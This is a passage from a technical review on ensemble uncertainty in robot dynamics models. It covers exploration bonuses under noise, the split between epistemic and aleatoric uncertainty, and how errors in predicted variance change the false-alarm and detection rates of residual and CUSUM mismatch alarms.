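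The relative error of the variance estimate falls slowly as members are added, to 47% with 10 members and 20% with 51. Chua and colleagues found five members sufficient in all their experiments, but they judged this by the reward their controller earned. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025), ensembles of up to 100 networks forecast the El Niño climate cycle, and the forecasts stopped improving at about 10 to 20 members. That is enough for a good average forecast, but with 20 members the variance estimate at a single input would still have a relative error of 32% under the Gaussian formula.

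The measured disagreement also rose with ensemble size. Some rise is expected, because McAfee and Barnes divide by $M$, which makes the estimate 20% too low on average for five members and 1% too low for 100.

### The noisy television problem

An exploring agent can mistake noise for something it could learn. In many exploration experiments, the agent gets a bonus, called an *intrinsic reward*, for reaching states that its model predicts badly. If the agent finds a television showing random images, it can never predict the next one, so it keeps collecting the bonus and stops exploring. Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*.

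*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the idea by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error learned to reach the goal far more slowly than they did without the television, though some eventually reached it consistently.

A bonus for disagreement behaves differently. In the cart example, after $n$ visits to a place, the average squared prediction error is $\sigma_*^2+\sigma_*^2/n$, while the disagreement is only $\sigma_*^2/n$:

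| Bonus | Calm, 10 visits | Windy, 10 visits | Calm, 1,000 visits | Windy, 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.044 | 1.1 | 0.04004 | 1.001 |
| Disagreement | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |

The error bonus levels off at the noise variance, but the disagreement bonus keeps falling, though from a higher starting point in the windy place. An agent that always goes where disagreement is highest would eventually visit the windy place about 25 times as often as the calm one. That makes sense for learning both averages equally well, but it wastes visits if the goal is to find new places.

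Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, tested a disagreement bonus with five bootstrapped networks that predicted a mean but no variance. In one test, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough samples, the disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both, while a bonus for prediction error stayed high for the random digits. The disagreement agent also did better than one rewarded for prediction error in a maze with a television, but the two did about equally well without the television.

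*URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that explore without an external reward, describes disagreement as safe from the noisy television once the agent has explored the noisy region thoroughly. An agent with limited time may never explore it that thoroughly. In another maze with a television, *Beyond Surprise* (2023) compared several bonuses, including disagreement, with an agent that had no bonus. Only the paper's own method, which adds a memory of past surprises, beat the agent without a bonus, by 0.9 to 0.85.

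### Exploration methods that allow for noise

One remedy is to subtract the predicted noise from the prediction error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a single network to predict a mean and a variance, and used the bonus

$$r=(s'-\mu)^2-\eta\,\sigma^2,$$

averaged over the coordinates of the observation, where $\eta$ sets how much of the noise to subtract. In a grid of rooms, a television greatly reduced the number of states that an error-driven agent visited, but hardly affected theirs. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, their agent did better than three other curiosity methods when one action produced random images. Two of those methods were better when there was no such distraction.

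The Atari game *Bank Heist* also has a noise trap built into the original game. Leaving the maze and coming back moves the banks at random, and an agent driven by prediction error did this repeatedly. Subtracting the predicted noise from the error made the agent cover more of the maze but lowered its game score, because leaving and returning had earned points when a bank happened to appear on top of the car.

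Even with $\eta=1$ and a perfect noise estimate, the average bonus on the cart is $\sigma_*^2/n$, the same as for disagreement. The bonus also inherits any error in the predicted variance:

- **Absorbed bias:** if the mean is wrong by 0.3 and the variance has risen to 0.13 to match, the bonus is zero on average, and the agent ignores a place where its model is wrong.
- **Memorised noise:** if the variance has collapsed to zero, the full prediction error comes back as a bonus, and so does the trap.

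Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not be exact and that the variance may be unreliable in unfamiliar states.

*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) computes its exploration bonus by multiplying the prediction error by the disagreement of an ensemble, rather than by predicting a variance. The bonus disappears once the members agree, even if the error remains. But members trained on the same noise may agree while their predictions are still wrong.

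A more recent method, from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), rewards improvement in the dynamics model's predictions. It trains a second network to predict how large the model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is the logarithm of that earlier error minus the logarithm of the current one. For the cart, going from 10 to 11 landings lowers the expected squared error from $\sigma_*^2(1+1/10)$ to $\sigma_*^2(1+1/11)$. The noise variance cancels in the difference of the logarithms, which is 0.008 in both the calm place and the windy one. Individual bonuses would vary widely on such a simple system, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. With images, averaging the error over thousands of pixels reduces this variation.

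Hou and colleagues also compared several methods on a simulated car in a valley. The car's state is its position and velocity. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random observations. The table shows the share of the state space that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
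| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Disagreement lost a third of its coverage when noise was added, far less than prediction error lost. The method that subtracts predicted noise covered little even without noise, so noise alone doesn't explain its low score. Learning progress scored highest in the noisy version, but its standard deviation across runs was 14.6 percentage points, so five runs are too few to establish its 6-point lead over disagreement.

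## Does disagreement between members measure ignorance at all?

Networks trained on the same data disagree because of their random initial weights and the order of their training examples, neither of which depends on the system being modelled. Their disagreement may therefore overstate or understate epistemic uncertainty, or even vary with something else.

### The case for ensembles

The best argument for ensembles is their record. Jain and Bates summarize earlier studies of ordinary deep ensembles, whose members all train on the same data. Their predictions were well calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The ensembles were also good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and likely mistakes. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard. But good calibration is evidence about total uncertainty,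 and an ensemble can get the total right while dividing it incorrectly between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Some evidence comes from dynamics models. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published ensemble of five networks that predict the movements of a four-legged robot. Over predictions of up to 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that sorting the predictions by disagreement also sorts them by error. Errors tend to grow with each step, but disagreement ranked them better than the step number did. Khan and Šiljak found a weaker correlation of 0.56 for predictions one step ahead.

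Jain and Bates explain the good record by comparing ordinary ensembles with a bootstrap. They treat the mutual information under the correct Bayesian posterior as the right answer, and prove that a bootstrap estimate approaches it as the dataset grows. To measure where the bootstrap estimate comes from, they made 25 randomly reweighted versions of the training data from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and trained 25 networks on each. Disagreement among networks that shared a version came from training randomness, and the rest came from data sampling. They also trained an ordinary ensemble on the original data. The table gives average sizes relative to the part from training randomness.

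| Task | Part from data sampling | Ordinary ensemble's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions (900 images) | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News articles | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Training randomness was the larger part every time, and the ordinary ensembles captured that part. (One sentence in the paper's introduction states that they capture the data-sampling part, but the abstract, derivation and results all contradict it.) By these figures, an ordinary ensemble's estimate is nearly 90% of the bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 and about half of it on the skin lesions, where data were scarcest.

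The explanation has a gap because the proof assumes that training finds the single best set of weights for its data. If it did, members trained on the same data would be identical, and an ordinary ensemble would report no epistemic uncertainty. So the proof supports the part of the disagreement that comes from data sampling, while ordinary ensembles measure the part that comes from randomness in training. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their assumptions can be unrealistic for neural networks. They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. A bigger ensemble may well improve the predictions, but it would be strange for a measure of ignorance about the world to fall without new data.

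### Ignorance that more of the same data cannot remove

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the usual measure, mutual information.

The proof uses a world with two regions and a hidden coin, which has landed heads or tails with equal probability. All the training data come from the first region, where each outcome is a fresh coin toss, independent of the hidden coin. The task is to predict an outcome in the second region, where every outcome matches the hidden coin.

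The uncertainty stays at $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, even after a million observations from the first region, because they contain no information about the hidden coin. None of it is aleatoric, since anyone who knew how the coin had landed could predict the outcome with certainty. All of it is therefore epistemic when measured by mutual information, even though more training data from the first region would not reduce it and a single observation from the second region would remove it. The unexplored corner of the hall is similar, because passes by the loading door provide no information about the corner's floor.

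Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a source of data, and divides it into three kinds:

- aleatoric uncertainty, such as the next gust by the door
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove, such as the average strength of the gusts after only ten passes
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove, such as the floor in the corner

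An ensemble that reports one epistemic number therefore can't tell its user whether to collect more data or different data.

Rare visits to the second region reduce the epistemic uncertainty there only slowly. Suppose outcomes there match the hidden coin only 90% of the time. The epistemic part is then 0.368 nats, and Young's bounds imply that ten observations from the second region reduce it to less than 0.01. But if only one training observation in 10,000 comes from there, at least a quarter of the 0.368 nats remains, on average, after 7,800 training observations in total.

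### Are the definitions sound?

Young's example is part of a longer dispute about what "epistemic" and "aleatoric" mean. According to Young, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that the distinction depends on the chosen model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) adds that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge. A roll of a fair die is the standard example of pure chance, but it is also a physical process that more knowledge might make predictable.

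Fixing the state and the action resolves much of this for a dynamics model. Ignorance of the hidden coin is then uncertainty about the transition distribution, and this removes the contradiction because the uncertainty is epistemic whether or not anyone can visit the second region.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes the broader complaint that researchers use two words for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the randomness of the data-generating process, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or the average uncertainty its members currently predict. Suppose all the members of a cart model overshoot by 0.3 and more data would not correct them. The first variance is 0.04, and the second is 0.13 because it includes the squared overshoot of 0.09. The third is the noise term, which is only an estimate of either.

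The paper proposes starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the loss they expect even from their best choice. With squared error as the loss, this is the variance, and with logarithmic loss it is the entropy, so the choice between the two decompositions follows from the decision. The reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty from further data. After ten landings, the total variance for the cart is 0.044. Ten more would lower it to 0.042, and unlimited landings to 0.04. This definition also fits Young's point, because the modeller has to say which data would come next.

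In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer and colleagues object to the entropy measures themselves. Jain and Bates accept that mutual information has drawbacks but defend their choice by citing its wide use, conceptual basis and practical success. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defends it more narrowly, as a measure that can help in choosing what to observe next. Mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall, but it approximates how much information the next observation would give about the model's parameters. This makes it more useful to an exploring robot than to someone who needs a variance to set an alarm threshold.

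### Testing whether more data would help

Young also derives a test for whether more data from the same source could reduce the uncertainty at a given input. If the data can't distinguish between the possible worlds, mutual information can't fall as data accumulate, and it may rise. In one simulation, two possible worlds were identical between positions −3 and 3, where all the data lay, and differed outside that range. At position 4, the mutual information rose from 0.0115 nats with two observations to 0.0145 with 32. The extra data had reduced uncertainty about the curve near the edge of the range, which made the two worlds' predictions just outside it easier to tell apart.

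A clear fall in mutual information is therefore evidence that the data can be used to tell the worlds apart. The test estimates mutual information at a small and a large sample size, averaging over many simulated datasets. It rejects the hypothesis that the worlds are indistinguishable if the fall exceeds a threshold, set to limit the chance of a false rejection to 5%. With 8,000 datasets at each size, the threshold was 0.021 nats. The test rejected the hypothesis in all ten runs on distinguishable worlds, where the fall averaged 0.036 nats, and in none of the ten runs on indistinguishable worlds.

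The test works in only one direction, since a flat curve could also mean that learning is slow. It also requires the mutual information itself, which Young could compute because the possible worlds were known. A robot's operator doesn't know them and would have to use ensemble disagreement instead, but Young argues that this substitute can't be trusted.

### Members that agree on a hedge

An earlier objection, from Bengs and colleagues (2022), concerns single networks that output their own epistemic uncertainty. According to Young's summary, they proved that minimising a loss doesn't favour faithful estimates of that uncertainty. In the hidden coin example, a network that puts all its weight on a 50% chance of heads and one that splits its weight equally between 10% and 90% both give heads a 50% chance overall, so a loss that scores only the overall prediction can't distinguish them. *Position*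 adds that the regularisation setting largely determines these networks' epistemic estimates, so the estimates are meaningful only relative to one another.

Ensembles escape this objection because each member only has to predict the outcome, and the loss rewards honest predictions. But Young's first theorem on ensembles shows that honest prediction can remove the disagreement. The theorem applies to networks trained on many simulated worlds and then used to predict in a new one. The best prediction in the second region is a 50% chance of each outcome. If training succeeds, every member learns this prediction and the disagreement falls to zero, even though the result of the coin flip is still unknown. In an ensemble of correct posterior samples, half the members would predict heads and half would predict tails.

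Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the version with 90% matches, where the true epistemic part is 0.368 nats. The ensembles' estimate of it fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. The prediction was right, so a calibration check would not have revealed the underestimate.

A similar failure could affect a dynamics ensemble trained in simulation. Suppose a modeller simulates many carts with the hidden friction described earlier, so that half always land 0.3 too far and half 0.3 too short, and then uses the ensemble on one real cart. These are the possible results:

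| Ensemble | Predicted mean errors | Noise term | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior samples | +0.3 or −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Fully trained networks | 0 for every member | 0.13 | 0 |

Both ensembles report a total variance of 0.13, but only the first one's noise term is right for this cart.

### Disagreement left over from the initial weights

Young's second theorem covers the opposite situation, where the data leave some weights undetermined. Take a model that predicts how far a robot skids as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1=1$ on concrete, $x_2=1$ on tile, and each is zero otherwise. If all the training data come from concrete, every member learns the same $w_1$. The gradient for $w_2$ is the residual multiplied by $x_2$, which is always zero on concrete, so each member keeps its random initial value of $w_2$. On tile, the members' disagreement is therefore the variance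 of those initial values.

The general result is for linear models with more weights than observations, fitted exactly to noise-free data by gradient descent. If the initial weights have variance $\alpha^2$, the members' predictions at an input $x$ have variance

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of the input that lies outside every direction covered by the training data. If the true weights were drawn with variance $\tau^2$, the correct epistemic variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the right answer on tile is 0.25. Initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 give 0.01, and a standard deviation of 1 gives 1.

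Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 observations. The formula's median error was 1.9%, and the ensembles matched the true variance only where $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

The two formulas also partly support the use of ensembles. Both have the factor $\lVert Px\rVert^2$, so in this model the disagreement is zero where the data determine the answer, and it ranks all other inputs correctly. Its only error is in scale, which is wrong by the same factor everywhere.

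### How well do the theorems fit dynamics ensembles?

Young tested no dynamics models. The theorem on hedging applies to an ensemble trained across many simulated systems, but not to one trained on recordings of a single robot. Those recordings contain no outcomes from the unexplored region, so nothing in the loss makes the members give the same hedged prediction there. The theorem also requires a bounded measure of disagreement. The variance of predicted positions is unbounded, so the proof would need further conditions to cover it.

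The theorem on initial weights describes the unexplored corner better, though it leaves out noise, the bootstrap and the non-linearity of real networks. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* argues that bootstrap resampling makes the spread "a genuine disagreement signal", which is reasonable where there are data to resample. But if every recording comes from concrete, every resample does too, and $w_2$ keeps its initial value.

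Adding a penalty on large weights would shrink $w_2$ to zero in every member, so the ensemble would agree on a surface it had never seen. Young notes that earlier work addresses this by drawing each member's initial weights from a realistic prior and keeping the member anchored to them during training. The members can then behave like posterior samples. In a non-linear network, however, training on concrete also changes the predictions on tile, and it is much harder to choose a prior over weights that represents sensible beliefs about floors.

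### Are the two estimates separate in practice?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods of estimating uncertainty on image classification. Twelve of them, including deep ensembles, allow the entropy decomposition. With these methods, if either the aleatoric or the epistemic estimate was high, the other nearly always was too. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

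Some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. To see how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same images, and found correlations of at most 0.45. They conclude that the decomposition causes the rest. However, for nearly all the methods, even the best estimates of aleatoric uncertainty had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement, so this comparison can't set a firm limit on how much correlation is inevitable.

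The benchmark also compared ways of detecting slightly corrupted images. Measures based on disagreement were often not the best. A separate method came first by measuring how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, but it had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity and lost its lead on stronger ones. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary network's uncertainty, so Mucsányi and colleagues suggest combining two specialised estimates instead of splitting one.

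These correlations don't transfer directly to Gaussian transition models, because a classifier's two estimates come from the same class probabilities, whereas a dynamics network outputs its mean and variance separately. A high correlation can also be correct. If the cart has ten recorded landings for every place, the correct disagreement term is always a tenth of the noise variance, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. A test would have to include places with different amounts of data to show that the terms are confused.

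### Graph networks that hardly disagree

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) reports that the members of graph network ensembles disagree too little. Graph networks make predictions for connected items, such as roads or atoms, by passing information between neighbours. On image tasks, five-member ensembles typically assigned about 20% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single network did. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification and usually about 5% for regression.

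The regression models split total variance into a noise term and a disagreement term, as dynamics ensembles do. On two of the three main regression datasets, leaving out the disagreement term barely changed the likelihood. The gain came from averaging the members' means. Members should disagree little when they have plenty of data, but these members also agreed on shifted test data where their errors were larger.

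Vieira and colleagues trace this to smoothing. Graph networks tend to give neighbouring nodes similar predictions, and training fixes the predictions at the labelled nodes, so the members' predictions can differ little in between. In a chain of three nodes whose two ends have known values of zero, if the middle prediction is $z$, the squared differences between neighbours add up to $2z^2$. If smoothing keeps that sum to at most 0.02 on average across members, the variance of their predictions at the middle node can't exceed 0.01, however little information the training data contain about that node.

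Dynamics ensembles for state vectors usually use ordinary networks, which lack this smoothing. In the paper's demonstration, ordinary networks disagreed freely between the labelled nodes. The low disagreement on graphs is therefore weak evidence about PETS-style models, but the argument applies to any design that forces members towards the same answer where there are no data.

### Evidence from robot models

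Sharing layers between members is one such design. In the published ensemble that Singh tested, each member shared 89% of its parameters with the others, and only small output networks differed. Singh also built ensembles with this design and others with fully independent networks, then compared their average squared error one step ahead with the squared error implied by the disagreement between members.

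| Ensemble | Actual squared error ÷ implied squared error |
|---|---|
| Published model, shared layers | 174 |
| Singh's models, shared layers | 7.6 |
| Singh's models, independent members | 2.6 |

The last two figures come from only four test trajectories, and the independent ensembles also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that the disagreement is too small, because the actual error includes any noise in the data, which disagreement isn't meant to cover. On the cart, after ten landings, the ratio would be 11 even if the disagreement term were perfect.

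Singh could not use the published model's noise estimates to allow for this. The model's code draws a random next state from each predicted Gaussian and penalises the squared error of that draw. On average, this loss is $(s'-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$, which is lowest when the predicted variance is zero, whatever the true noise, so the predicted standard deviations had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average error.

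Disagreement may fail even to rank errors correctly away from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five networks that predict image features. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error when a trained controller chose the actions, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. Khan and Šiljak found that the correlation in their image-based models fell to about 0.2 after 15 steps.

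Disagreement may track error better in models that predict state vectors than in image-based ones. In *Biased Dreams*, image-based simulations drifted back to familiar-looking states, where disagreement shrank although the prediction was wrong. A state-based ensemble on the half-cheetah became unstable instead, and its estimated uncertainty was high. But the state-based simulations were chosen for having the highest and lowest disagreement, so they can't show how often disagreement is low when a prediction is wrong.

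In Singh's robot model, which also predicts state vectors, the standard deviation still ranked predictions well over long simulations, but it was far too small. The published code feeds the average prediction back to every member at each step, so the members' individual errors never drive them apart. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a correct Gaussian. Letting each member continue from its own predictions, as in TS∞, raised this to 33%. A single correction factor would fix the scale everywhere in Young's linear model, but the published robot model needed its standard deviation multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 42 over 368 steps. A correction tuned on short predictions would therefore leave the standard deviations of long ones far too small.

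## How does misattribution change the behaviour of a mismatch alarm?

Most mismatch alarms compare a prediction with what happened, so an error in the predicted variance changes how large a discrepancy must be to trigger them. The size of the effect depends on which quantity the alarm monitors and how it combines evidence from successive steps.

### Four quantities to monitor

Let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the members' predicted means and $\hat\sigma^2$ the predicted variance that the alarm uses.

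| Quantity | Formula | Uses the observed next state | Uses the predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement term | $\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$ | no | no |
| Raw residual | $\lvert s'-\bar\mu\rvert$ | yes | no |
| Normalised residual | $\lvert s'-\bar\mu\rvert/\hat\sigma$ | yes | yes |
| Negative log-likelihood | $\frac{(s'-\bar\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln(2\pi\hat\sigma^2)$ | yes | yes |

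The disagreement term depends only on the state and the action. Suppose the cart starts from a familiar position, receives a familiar command, and lands 0.6 short because of a worn wheel. The five networks return the same five means as before the wheel wore down, so a disagreement alarm can't react to this step. It may react later if the fault carries the cart somewhere with little training data, but only because the place is unfamiliar.

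The other three quantities use the observed landing. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that a large raw residual can still come from either an abnormal transition or a normal one that is hard to predict. Dividing the residual by the predicted standard deviation is meant to distinguish the two, but does so only if that standard deviation is accurate.

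Some scores depend on the predicted variance less obviously. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe a detector called PEDM ("probabilistic ensemble dynamics model"). It draws possible next states from every member and scores a transition by the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest draw. A wider Gaussian puts more draws far from the mean. With many draws, the distance to the nearest one is roughly inversely proportional to the predicted density at the observed state. If the observed state is 0.6 from the predicted mean, raising the variance from 0.04 to 0.13 makes that density 12.5 times higher, so the nearest draw is typically 12.5 times closer.

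### One step of the cart

A Gaussian variable falls more than 2.576 standard deviations from its mean 1% of the time. An alarm that fires when the normalised residual exceeds 2.576 should therefore give a false alarm on 1% of normal steps. With the correct variance of 0.04, it fires when the cart lands more than 0.515 from the prediction.

Now suppose a change moves every landing by 0.6. The residuals then average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the chance that one exceeds 0.515 is

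$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.6-0.515}{0.2}\right)=\Phi(0.42)\approx 66\%,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. The table repeats the calculation for the errors described in earlier sections.

| Ensemble | Predicted variance | False alarms per step | Detects landings 0.6 shorter | Detects landings 0.6 further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.04 | 1% | 66% | 66% |
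| Variance too high, mean correct | 0.13 | 0.0003% | 5% | 5% |
| Variance too low, mean correct | 0.01 | 20% | 96% | 96% |
| All members predict 0.3 too far | 0.13 | 0.08% | 44% | 0.1% |

In the second row, the alarm fires only beyond 0.93, so it misses 19 of 20 changed landings. It raises about three false alarms in a million steps, so its operator might conclude that it works very well. In the third row, the alarm catches nearly every changed landing but also fires about 200 times in 1,000 normal steps.

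The last row has the same variance as the second, but the extra 0.09 comes from a shared bias. Normal residuals average −0.3, so shortening every landing by 0.6 moves the average to −0.9, close to the threshold, while lengthening every landing by 0.6 moves it to +0.3. Because the alarm ignores the sign of the residual, the quantity it monitors has the same distribution before and after the lengthening, and no threshold on that quantity can detect the change.

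Averaging residuals over several steps helps in some of these cases. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, Gardille and Ahmad (2023) test whether the average residual over a window differs from zero. They estimate the standard deviation with a second network trained on separate normal data, so the estimate doesn't shrink if the first network memorises noise. For a window of $n$ steps on the cart, the threshold becomes $2.576\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$.

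With a variance of 0.13 and a correct mean, a four-step window raises detection of the 0.6 shift from 5% on a single step to 91%. With the shared bias, the false-alarm rate is 5% for a four-step window and 91% for a 16-step window. Averaging shrinks the noise but leaves the bias, while the threshold shrinks as if the whole 0.13 were independent noise. An alarm that is not sensitive enough on single steps can therefore be far too sensitive over longer windows. When the variance is too low, at 0.01, the false-alarm rate is 20% for every window length.

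### Noise term or total variance?

An alarm can take $\hat\sigma^2$ from the noise term alone or from the total variance. Suppose the average prediction is uncertain, with a variance of 0.02, as in the first five-member example. Normal residuals then have a variance of 0.06, and an alarm based on the noise term gives false alarms on 3.5% of steps. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) uses the total variance, which restores the rate to 1% in this example.

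Using the total variance also raises the threshold from 0.515 to 0.63. If the average prediction is right, detection of the 0.6 shift falls from 66% to 44%. Greater disagreement therefore makes this kind of residual alarm less likely to fire, while making a disagreement alarm more likely to fire. An operator who wants to detect both unfamiliar places and changed dynamics needs to monitor them separately.

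### Thresholds carried from quiet places to noisy ones

Suppose each alarm's threshold gives 1% false alarms on the calm stretch of track from earlier, where the noise variance is 0.04. The cart then drives into the windy stretch, where the noise variance is 1 and nothing has changed since training.

| Monitored quantity | False alarms in the windy stretch |
|---|---|
| Disagreement term, ten landings per input | 97% of inputs |
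| Raw residual | 61% of steps |
| Negative log-likelihood | 6.5% of steps |
| Normalised residual | 1% of steps |

The last three figures assume that the predicted mean and variance are correct. The disagreement term estimates the variance of the members' means, which is about 0.004 at a calm input and 0.1 at a windy one. An estimate from five members varies by chance, and it exceeds 0.0106 at 1% of inputs on the calm stretch and almost everywhere on the windy stretch. The networks return the same means on every visit until someone retrains the ensemble, so the alarm goes off each time the cart returns to an input where the estimate exceeds 0.0106.

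Setting the disagreement threshold in the windy stretch causes the opposite problem. The threshold is then 0.27, so disagreement on the calm stretch has to reach about 83 times its average to set off the alarm.

The log-likelihood gives extra false alarms because of its second term, $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\hat\sigma^2)$. This term grows with the predicted variance, so a smaller normalised residual is enough to cross the threshold where the predicted variance is larger. The log-likelihood and the normalised residual rank landings identically at a single input, and differ only when one threshold covers inputs with different noise.

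### When only the noise changes

A loose wheel bearing might scatter the cart's landings more without moving their average. The table shows how this change appears if the ensemble keeps predicting a variance of 0.04.

| True noise variance | Disagreement term | Residuals beyond 0.515 | Average squared normalised residual | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (no change) | unchanged | 1% | 1 | −0.19 |
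| 0.16 | unchanged | 20% | 4 | 1.31 |
| 0.01 | unchanged | almost none | 0.25 | −0.57 |

*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) lists as one advantage of the squared normalised residual that it responds to changes in both the mean and the spread of the residual. For several coordinates it becomes $r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r$, where $r$ is the vector of residuals and $\Sigma$ is their predicted covariance.

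The second row has the same false-alarm figure as the ensemble that predicted 0.01 when the truth was 0.04, because the true variance is four times the predicted one in both cases. An operator can't tell from the residuals alone whether the cart changed or the ensemble was wrong from the start. To do that, the operator needs a record of how often the alarm fired on normal data that the ensemble had not trained on.

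Noise can also fall, for example if a sensor freezes and repeats an old reading of a slow-moving quantity. An alarm that fires only on large residuals then fires less often, so detecting the drop requires a lower limit as well as an upper one. Mittag and colleagues found a similar effect in their detector, which compares how likely a transition is forwards and backwards in time. On the video game *Breakout*, measuring deviation from the normal value in either direction separated changed steps from normal ones with a score of 0.922, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Looking only for high values scored 0.491, and only for low values 0.548.

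### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises earlier detectors for deciding from each step's score alone and ignoring the history. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test uses the history. It keeps a running total

$$W_t=\max(0,\ W_{t-1}+L_t),\qquad L_t=\ln\frac{p_1(s'\mid s,a)}{p_0(s'\mid s,a)},$$

and fires when $W_t$ passes a threshold $h$. Here $p_0$ is the normal transition distribution and $p_1$ is the changed one. Normal steps lower the total on average, and the floor at zero stops a long normal period from building up credit against a later change.

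For the worn wheel that makes every landing 0.2 short, let $x=\bar\mu-s'$ be the shortfall. The ratio of the two Gaussians simplifies to

$$L_t=\frac{0.2}{\hat\sigma^2}\,(x-0.1),$$

which is $5(x-0.1)$ for the correct variance. It averages −0.5 per step before the change and +0.5 after it.

Alegre and colleagues cite two classical results for this test. Setting $h=|\ln\alpha|$ keeps the false-alarm rate (one divided by the average number of steps to a false alarm) at or below $\alpha$. The average detection delay is then roughly $|\ln\alpha|$ divided by the KL divergence between the changed and normal distributions. For $\alpha=1/1000$, the threshold is 6.9 and the delay for the worn wheel is about $6.9/0.5 \approx 14$ steps. The one-step alarm fires on only 6% of landings with the worn wheel, and its false-alarm rate is ten times this CUSUM's maximum.

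Both results assume that $p_0$ and $p_1$ are known. The next table uses a standard approximation for Gaussian data to show what happens when the variance is wrong but the mean is right.

| Predicted variance | Average steps to a false alarm | Average steps to detect the worn wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 6,400 | 14 |
| 0.13 | more than 30 billion | 45 |
| 0.01 | 28 | 4 |

When the variance is a quarter of its true value, a test designed to run at least 1,000 steps between false alarms runs only 28. A variance that is too high slows detection but doesn't prevent it.

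A shared bias is worse. If all members predict 0.3 too far and have learned a variance of 0.13, normal shortfalls average 0.3, so the total rises by 0.31 per step and passes 6.9 after about 23 steps, even though nothing is wrong with the cart. Hidden friction that keeps the landings 0.3 short for a whole run has the same effect during that run. Biases below 0.1 do not make the total climb this way, because the test subtracts 0.1, called the *slack*, from every shortfall.

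Even an unbiased estimate of the mean can disturb the test. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) describes the effect of estimation error on these tests as profound. On the cart, a mean estimated from 100 landings has a standard error of 0.02. An error of that size in one direction shortens the average time to a false alarm from 6,400 steps to about 2,000, while the same error in the other direction lengthens it to about 22,000.

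### How a small variance error accumulates

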